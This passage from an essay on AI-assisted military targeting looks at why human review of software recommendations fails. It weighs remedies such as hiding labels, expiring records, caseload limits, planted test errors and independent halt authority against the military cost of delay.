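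A state remains legally responsible for what its forces do, whatever software they use. Just Security says that commanders and individuals also remain responsible, but that responsibility becomes harder to assign when bad data, an inaccurate output and poor oversight all contribute to a death. Each person involved can then say, often truthfully, that someone else's mistake mattered more.

Senator Adam Schiff has proposed naming a commander who would be accountable for each engagement or class of engagements. Whether this creates another crumple zone depends on which commander the Pentagon names. A captain who must approve whatever arrives in the queue would be easy to blame, whereas a general who decides how many targets the staff must produce, and how long they may spend on each, would be responsible and also have the power to change how the work is done.

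### The argument about systematic killing

In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz, who study the ethics of war, raise an objection that would apply even if the machine never misidentified anyone. They respond to people who welcome autonomous weapons because machines feel no anger or fear, pointing out that some of the worst killing in history was calm, organised and methodical.

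Renic and Schwarz argue that systematic killing devalues the people targeted, because the process treats them as items of a certain type to be found and removed. They argue that it also weakens the moral agency of those who kill, because each participant performs a small technical task and has less reason to think about the death that results. They think autonomous weapons reproduce both effects and in some cases make them worse.

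The article's argument about autonomous weapons doesn't depend on removing the human. *Inhuman-in-the-Loop* (2023), an essay by the same two authors for the law blog Opinio Juris, raised similar concerns about Israel's targeting software in Gaza. An officer who pastes hundreds of names into a tracking program takes part in a systematic process, even though his role is to approve it.

One objection is that soldiers have also massacred villagers out of rage, fear and a wish for revenge. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued for years that machines might follow the law of war better than people under such pressure. B. trusted the statistical procedure over a grieving soldier for the same reason. Renic and Schwarz can accept all this, since both anger and indifference can lead to atrocities. But they have to show that the methodical process is worse than what would replace it, and whether it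 is worse may vary from one army to another.

Another objection is that war has always involved killing people as members of a category. The law allows a soldier to shoot someone because he is an enemy soldier, without knowing anything else about him. If treating people as members of a category is wrong in itself, then an artillery barrage on a trench is also wrong, and the argument becomes an argument for pacifism.

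Renic and Schwarz's first point is much stronger for people whom an army identifies by inference than for soldiers in a trench. A soldier in uniform knows which category he is in, as does everyone who sees him, and he can usually leave it by surrendering. A man whom software has labelled a fighter because of his phone records may be a civilian, and he doesn't know about the label and can't contest it or escape it by surrendering.

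A system can also enforce restraint consistently. An army could program its software to reject every strike on a family home, and the rule would hold even on the day after a massacre, when angry officers might otherwise ignore it. Large organisations can follow humane rules methodically, as Weber's official does when he refuses to favour a cousin. But somebody still has to choose the rules, and in Gaza, by the officers' account, commanders chose to allow 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant.

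The claim that such work weakens moral agency is partly factual, and the evidence is thin. B.'s remark about the machine's coldness supports it. Participants in the drone simulation were cautious about changing a "civilian" to an "enemy", which counts against it, though no real lives were at stake. To test Renic and Schwarz's claim properly, researchers would have to follow officers through months of this work and see whether they came to reject fewer strikes on moral grounds. Most approval screens probably don't record whether a strike was rejected for that reason.

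## Proposals for making human review effective

An army trying to improve its reviews could change what officers see before they decide and who is allowed to stop a strike. Hardly anyone has tested such changes in a targeting cell, so most of the evidence comes from laboratories, hospitals and airports, or from wars in which several things changed at once.

### Judging before seeing the label

A reviewer who sees the label "fighter" before the evidence will probably use it as a starting point. An army can prevent this by hiding the label until the reviewer has recorded an opinion of the evidence.

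In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested ways to stop people from relying too heavily on a program's advice. Their 199 participants chose healthier ingredients for meals, and most had help from a program that was sometimes wrong. In one version, people had to answer before they saw the advice, and in others they had to ask for it or wait for it. People followed wrong advice less often with these obstacles than when the screen simply showed the advice with an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the versions that worked best, so an army that let officers choose their favourite screen might end up with the least safe one. People who enjoy hard thinking also benefited more from the obstacles.

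A later test with professionals had mixed results. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi, Lungren and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who first recorded their own findings agreed with the tool less often, whether it was right or wrong. The task took them no longer, but when they disagreed with the tool they were less likely to ask a colleague. In targeting, an officer who stubbornly insists that the evidence is thin may let a target go. The more serious risk is that an officer who has already decided on "fighter" will ignore a warning and kill a family.

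Having reviewers give their own answer before they see the machine's is not enough if they cannot re-examine the evidence. In the drone simulation, where participants could not do so, they answered before seeing the robot's answer, and most still reversed theirs when the robot's differed.

In a targeting cell, the officer could look at a dated photograph and the raw reports, with the label hidden, and write down what the building is used for. An officer given a 2018 image of the Minab site would probably have written "school". Hiding the label would not have helped if the image was from 2013, because he would have written "part of a naval base".

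Even if the word "fighter" is hidden, an officer can infer the classification, because every file in the queue scored above the threshold. The cell could mix in files on people who scored far below it, so that "fighter" is no longer a safe guess. Adding one such file for every four above the threshold would increase the workload by a quarter.

### Evidence against the label

Andrew Moore, Central Command's first AI adviser, has described how software can strengthen a bad guess. A soldier suspects a house and thinks a black pickup parked nearby is connected to military activity. He asks an AI system for evidence that he is right, and within seconds it returns 15,000 items, but the house may still be the wrong one. The example comes from the Young Journalists Club (2026), an Iranian state-linked outlet with an obvious interest in making American targeting look reckless, but the reasoning is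 sound. The system returned the supporting evidence the soldier asked for, and many of the 15,000 items may come from one source.

The remedy is to include a search for contrary evidence in every file. The phone repairer's file would then include his trade, the other man in the register, and the fact that his score of 0.83 is barely above the threshold.

Psychologists have some evidence that asking people to imagine the opposite result works better than a general warning about bias. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston had students read research on the death penalty, which they tended to interpret in favour of what they already believed. Asking them whether they would have judged the same study the same way if its results had pointed in the other direction reduced this bias much more than telling them to be fair and unbiased, which did little.

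Officers would soon learn to skip objections if a program attached three weak ones to every file. A bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand is narrower and would send uncertain or anomalous outputs to further human review, according to Just Security. This focuses people's attention, but it depends on the system registering some uncertainty. The Minab record was old, but its label, "naval facility", showed no uncertainty.

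### Palantir's second machine check

Palantir reportedly added a version of the same remedy to Maven after the school strike: an automated re-review that looks for reasons to disqualify a target. The Los Angeles Times reported that it has already caught some anomalies, but that claim rests on one unnamed source and means little without knowing how many anomalies the re-review missed.

A rough calculation can show how good such a check has to be. Suppose 100 of 1,000 targets are wrong, and reviewers working without the check would catch 50 of them. With the check, software flags 60 of the wrong targets, and the reviewers reject all 60. If they review the rest as carefully as before, they catch half of the remaining 40, and 20 mistakes get through. If the absence of a flag reassures them so much that they catch only a tenth of the 40, 36 get through, which is still fewer than the 50 that get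 through without the check.

But if the software finds only 30 of the 100 errors, perhaps because it uses the same outdated database, the relaxed reviewers let through 63 of the remaining 70. That is more than if Palantir had not added the check. On these figures, the check must find at least 45 errors to make up for reviewers being less careful.

How the screen reports a clean result matters a great deal, because a green tick would give the officer another label to trust. A line such as "no image of this site since 2013" would instead leave the judgement to him and show him where to start checking.

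### Records that expire

CNN reported that the databases already contained warnings that records on Iranian sites were old, and that senior officers approved some of the targets anyway. This is an argument for blocking targets with old records as well as flagging them. Each record would show the date on which an analyst last established what the site was used for. After a set period, Maven would prevent users from moving the site towards a strike until somebody attached newer evidence.

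The date on a site's record must change only when someone has looked at the site. Officials repeatedly revalidated the Minab compound, so if a signature had been enough to change the date, the record would have looked current on the morning of the strike.

If 2% of military sites pass into civilian use each year, about 18% of the records will be wrong after ten years without a check. With yearly checks, the average record would be six months old and about 1% would be wrong. At 15 minutes a site, checking 10,000 sites would take 2,500 hours, or about 31 working days for ten analysts. Some sites would take far longer, because a photograph can show a playground but not who rents a warehouse.

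Entries on lists of protected places should also have expiry dates, but an embassy whose entry has expired should stay protected while someone checks whether it has moved. Such a rule might have led an American official to find the new Chinese embassy in Belgrade before an American aircraft bombed it.

No army has published a trial of expiry dates. The obvious drawback is that real military sites would drop off the list just when a war begins, and a commander in a hurry might order his staff to renew them all in bulk. An exception for emergencies would weaken the rule less than it seems, because if a launcher is firing from an expired site, somebody is presumably watching it, and that observation is new evidence.

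### A limit on each reviewer's caseload

Just Security asks whether anyone can judge independently while validating hundreds of recommendations under a deadline. An army could set a minimum review time for each recommendation or a maximum number of recommendations per shift.

A minimum review time is easy to evade, since an officer can open a file and read something else until the approval button becomes active. A maximum caseload removes the reason to rush, because officers who finish early get no more files. Either limit would force a commander who wants more targets to find more reviewers, and he might appoint clerks unless the rule also sets qualifications for them.

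Reviewing each target for half an hour would take relatively few people. In a sworn declaration, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said that American forces had struck 2,000 targets in 96 hours in Iran, or 500 a day. A reviewer who spends half an hour on each target can finish 16 in an eight-hour shift, so 32 reviewers a day could have covered them all. The Pentagon had hired about 166 people for civilian harm work a few years earlier. Days off, collecting new images and second opinions would all increase the number of reviewers needed, and trained targeting staff are scarce. Even so, a half-hour review appears to be within the American military's means.

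Extra time helps only if the reviewer has something to check. The Belgrade reviewers had three weeks, and B. in Gaza seems to have had minutes to spare for each name. A caseload limit is therefore most useful alongside a rule about what the officer must check.

### The British officers in the 2003 air operations centre

The closest thing to a wartime trial of slower review is John Fyfe's comparison of British and American shifts in the centre that ran the 2003 air campaign in Iraq. Fyfe, who had worked there as a duty officer, studied time-sensitive targets, which may move or hide before an aircraft arrives.

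According to *Kill Chain*, Fyfe attributed the British officers' habit of stopping to reconsider the risks to their "more reserved, conservative personalities". He thought this habit had "a very positive dampening effect" on a pace that could become chaotic. He wrote that the British officer in charge had many times stopped the operation from moving too fast, and that the British-led shifts had no friendly-fire incidents or significant collateral damage.

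This is encouraging, but it can't show that the slower pace prevented the accidents. The British officers' tighter rules of engagement may have ruled out the most dangerous strikes regardless of pace. Nobody assigned targets to shifts at random, so the British may also have had easier targets.

A clean record could also be luck. If one strike in 100 goes badly wrong and the British-led shifts approved 50 strikes, they had a 60% chance of no accident even if they were no more careful than anyone else.

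The American-led shifts also considered civilians. *Team reduces civilian casualties with exact targeting* (Stutz, 2003), an Air Force news story from that April, describes how the centre's team estimated the danger to civilians before a strike and then looked for ways to reduce it, such as using a different weapon. A military press office would naturally say so, but the procedure existed on every shift. If Fyfe is right, the shifts differed in how readily the person in charge would stop and use it.

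The comparison also leaves out the targets that escaped while British officers were deciding, so it can't show how much the pauses hurt the campaign. But officers could often pause even when time was shortest, which makes it harder to believe that planners working from a list of buildings have no time to do the same. An army that wanted to copy the British could hardly order its officers to be reserved, but it could adopt tighter rules and assure shift leaders that stopping a strike won't count against them.

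### Reasons for a yes as well as a no

An official who must explain only rejections has a reason to approve cases she thinks are probably wrong. The earlier calculation for the caseworker is easy to extend. If explaining a rejection takes *c* minutes, explaining an approval takes *a* minutes, and she would spend *L* minutes to avoid a mistake, she should reject when

*p* > ½ + (*c* − *a*)/2*L*,

where *p* is her estimate of the chance that the recommendation is wrong. When the two explanations take equally long, the extra term disappears and she rejects whatever she thinks is more likely wrong than right.

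If reviewers had to explain every decision, most of the time would go to approvals, because there are so many of them. Suppose a cell handles 500 targets a day and approves 95%. Explaining only the 25 rejections, at six minutes each, would take two and a half hours. Explaining all 500 decisions would take 50 hours. At two minutes each, the total would fall to about 17 hours, and approvals would still take as much explaining as rejections.

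*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) offers some experimental support for requiring reviewers to record their reasons. In a simulated flying task, people who knew they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-related errors. However, they expected someone to examine their choices, and reviewers will soon paste the same sentence into every form if nobody reads what they write. A useful form would require information that the label can't provide, such as the newest evidence of what a building is used for.

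### Planted errors

All these remedies are meant to help reviewers catch more mistakes, and an army can test whether the remedies work by slipping files with known errors into the queue.

Airport software already inserts images of weapons into X-rays of harmless bags and tells screeners at once whether they missed one. The practice also guards against boredom. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) found that people missed 7% of the objects they were looking for when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the images did. If mistakes on a target list are rare, reviewers will probably miss more of them, and planting some makes mistakes more common.

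A targeting cell could test its reviewers by planting known errors in the queue, such as the old file of a barracks that has since become a clinic. The share they catch would also give a rough estimate of how many real errors remain on the target list. Suppose reviewers catch 40% of the planted errors and, in the same month, 20 real ones. If real errors are about as hard to spot as planted ones, the queue held about 50 real errors, and about 30 got through.

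The cell would need many planted files. If reviewers catch four out of ten, their true catch rate could plausibly be from about 12% to 74%. If they catch 40 out of 100, the range narrows to roughly 30% to 50%.

This test carries a risk that airports don't face, because a fake target mistaken for a real one could lead to a bombing. Engineers would have to lock the planted files so that nobody could send their coordinates to a weapon, or run the test in a copy of the system. The Pentagon's inspector general, who is independent of the commands, would be a better choice to run the test than the officers whose reviewers are being tested.

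Congress has come close to this idea without adopting it. Senator Schiff's bill would require tests of how people and software work together in settings with a realistic civilian presence. But Just Security finds that few of the bills call for monitoring overreliance once a system is in use. Long shifts and a growing queue would begin to matter at that stage.

### Somebody with the power to halt

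The officer who doubted the Belgrade target had no formal role in targeting it, and the civilian harm staff never reviewed the Minab site. A remedy for both problems is to show the target list to a separate team and let that team stop a strike.

For example, any member of the review team could delay a strike on a fixed target for 24 hours, and only a senior commander could lift the hold, in writing and under his own name. A member with doubts would no longer have to persuade others by telephone while the aircraft is in the air. The team would need its own maps and sources, because a second office using the same database could not check the target independently.

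The best evidence for such staff is the research Crootof cites, in which special operations missions succeeded more often as they harmed fewer civilians. Better intelligence could explain both trends, so the research doesn't prove that the staff made the difference. But it suggests that protecting civilians doesn't have to make missions fail.

Deptula raises a different objection in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* He doubts that a targeting system built for counter-insurgency would be much use in a war with an equal such as China, where the pace and scale would be far greater. The Pentagon insisted in its action plan that its approach would work in both kinds of war. Deptula's objection is reasonable for a team that studies one house for days, but ports and barracks in a possible war with China are fixed, and a team can map their surroundings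 in peacetime.

Writing such a team into law offers limited protection. According to the magazine, the Trump administration sought to close the Pentagon's centre for civilian protection but first needed Congress to change the law requiring it. Senator Kelly's bill would legally require the Pentagon to have a civilian harm office. But planners can stop sending their lists to an office even if the law requires it to exist. Oversight posts can also stay empty. The Young Journalists Club reported that the Government Accountability Office found the Pentagon's responsible AI team had filled only three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026.

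### Logs that allow a decision to be reconstructed

The American military could not say whether it had used AI in particular strikes in Iraq in 2024. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, treats this as part of a wider failure to establish who is accountable for such strikes. Without a record of whether AI was used, neither investigators nor the military can learn much from a mistake.

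A useful log would record what the officer saw and for how long, which version of the model produced the label, the threshold setting, and the original source of each report. At Minab, such a log could establish whether the warnings about old intelligence ever appeared on the screens of the staff who used Maven. If the software showed where each report originated, officers could also catch circular reporting before a strike, such as five entries that all came from one phone intercept.

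The National Archives has told federal agencies to keep AI results as records when relying on them for decisions, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. Several of the Senate bills would go further for the military. Kelly's would require the Pentagon to keep records of targeting decisions, Gillibrand's would require audit mechanisms, and Schiff's would set up a repository of incidents and failures. The bills give little guidance on which details an investigator would need.

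Logs cost little compared with extra staff, but they can't stop a strike that is already under way, and the army that made the mistake controls them. Officers who know that software is timing them may also learn to keep files open longer without reading them. Planted errors would reveal this, which is a good reason to use them together with logs.

Congress may not settle any of this soon. Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's defence bill in July in protest at the war with Iran, and it was still stalled in late October, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. Members can still ask defence officials for information, and *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026), a Just Security article, sets out what they should ask about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians. The most revealing answers would be numbers, such as how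 many files a reviewer handles in a shift, how many he rejects, and how many known errors he catches.

### When waiting costs lives

The main objection to nearly all these remedies is that they take time, and armies that act slowly lose battles and soldiers. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Compressing the Kill Chain*, from March 2003, explains why the US Air Force wanted to save time at every stage of an attack. Serbian forces hid tanks under trees and Taliban fighters hid in caves, so aircraft had only a short time to attack them. A launcher that escapes during a review may fire on a town an hour later, and any assessment of human review should include those deaths.

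The military case for speed has not weakened since. Lyngaas (2026), in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, writes that whoever observes and decides fastest has an advantage. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told him that the question is how fast a country can risk running with scissors, and that the United States is sprinting. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026) advises European forces to delegate authority so that they can strike quickly and on a large scale, while keeping robust legal safeguards. The difficult part is deciding how much those safeguards should be allowed to slow the strikes.

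A simple calculation separates the cases. Let *e* be the chance that a target is wrong, *k* the chance that a check would reveal it, and *V* the number of civilians a mistaken strike would kill. Let *s* be the chance that a real target escapes during the check, and *F* the number of people it would then kill. The check saves lives on average if

*ekV* > (1 − *e*)*sF*.

Suppose *e* is 2%, *k* is 50% and *V* is ten for a launcher about to fire. The check saves an average of 0.1 lives. If *s* is 50% and *F* is four, the delay loses an average of nearly two, so the officer should fire. A naval office can't move, so *s* is close to zero and almost any useful check is worth making. A commander could reply that the people inside may leave once the war begins, or that the office will direct attacks in the meantime. He would then be claiming that *s* or *F* is high for that building, and he should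 be able to explain why.

| Decision | What limits the time | Where most checking belongs |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed building on a planned list | Usually the commander's own schedule | Before the strike, with a block on old records |
| A suspect whom software is tracking | His location changes, his alleged membership doesn't | Membership before tracking starts, civilians present just before the strike |
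| A launcher preparing to fire | The enemy | Rules and training in advance, then a brief look at live images |
| A missile that may be incoming | Seconds of flight time | The software's criteria, in peacetime |

Haste also carries military risks. In their letter to President Trump, two Democratic congressmen cited a near-miss in which American forces prepared to intercept a misidentified ship. They said the incident "could have easily precipitated a war with China". FedScoop reports their claim but gives no details of the incident, so it is hard to judge how close it came to starting a war.

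In urgent defence, a reviewer with seconds to decide can't read reasons on both sides, so the better remedies are those that engineers and commanders put in place beforehand. The case of the USS Vincennes shows how hard this is. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's system had correctly identified the airliner, while Crootof writes that it had marked the plane with the icon of a fighter jet. They disagree about who made the first mistake, but in both accounts the ship had information that contradicted the decision to fire. A display that showed this information next to the label would have given the crew a chance to notice the contradiction without delaying them.
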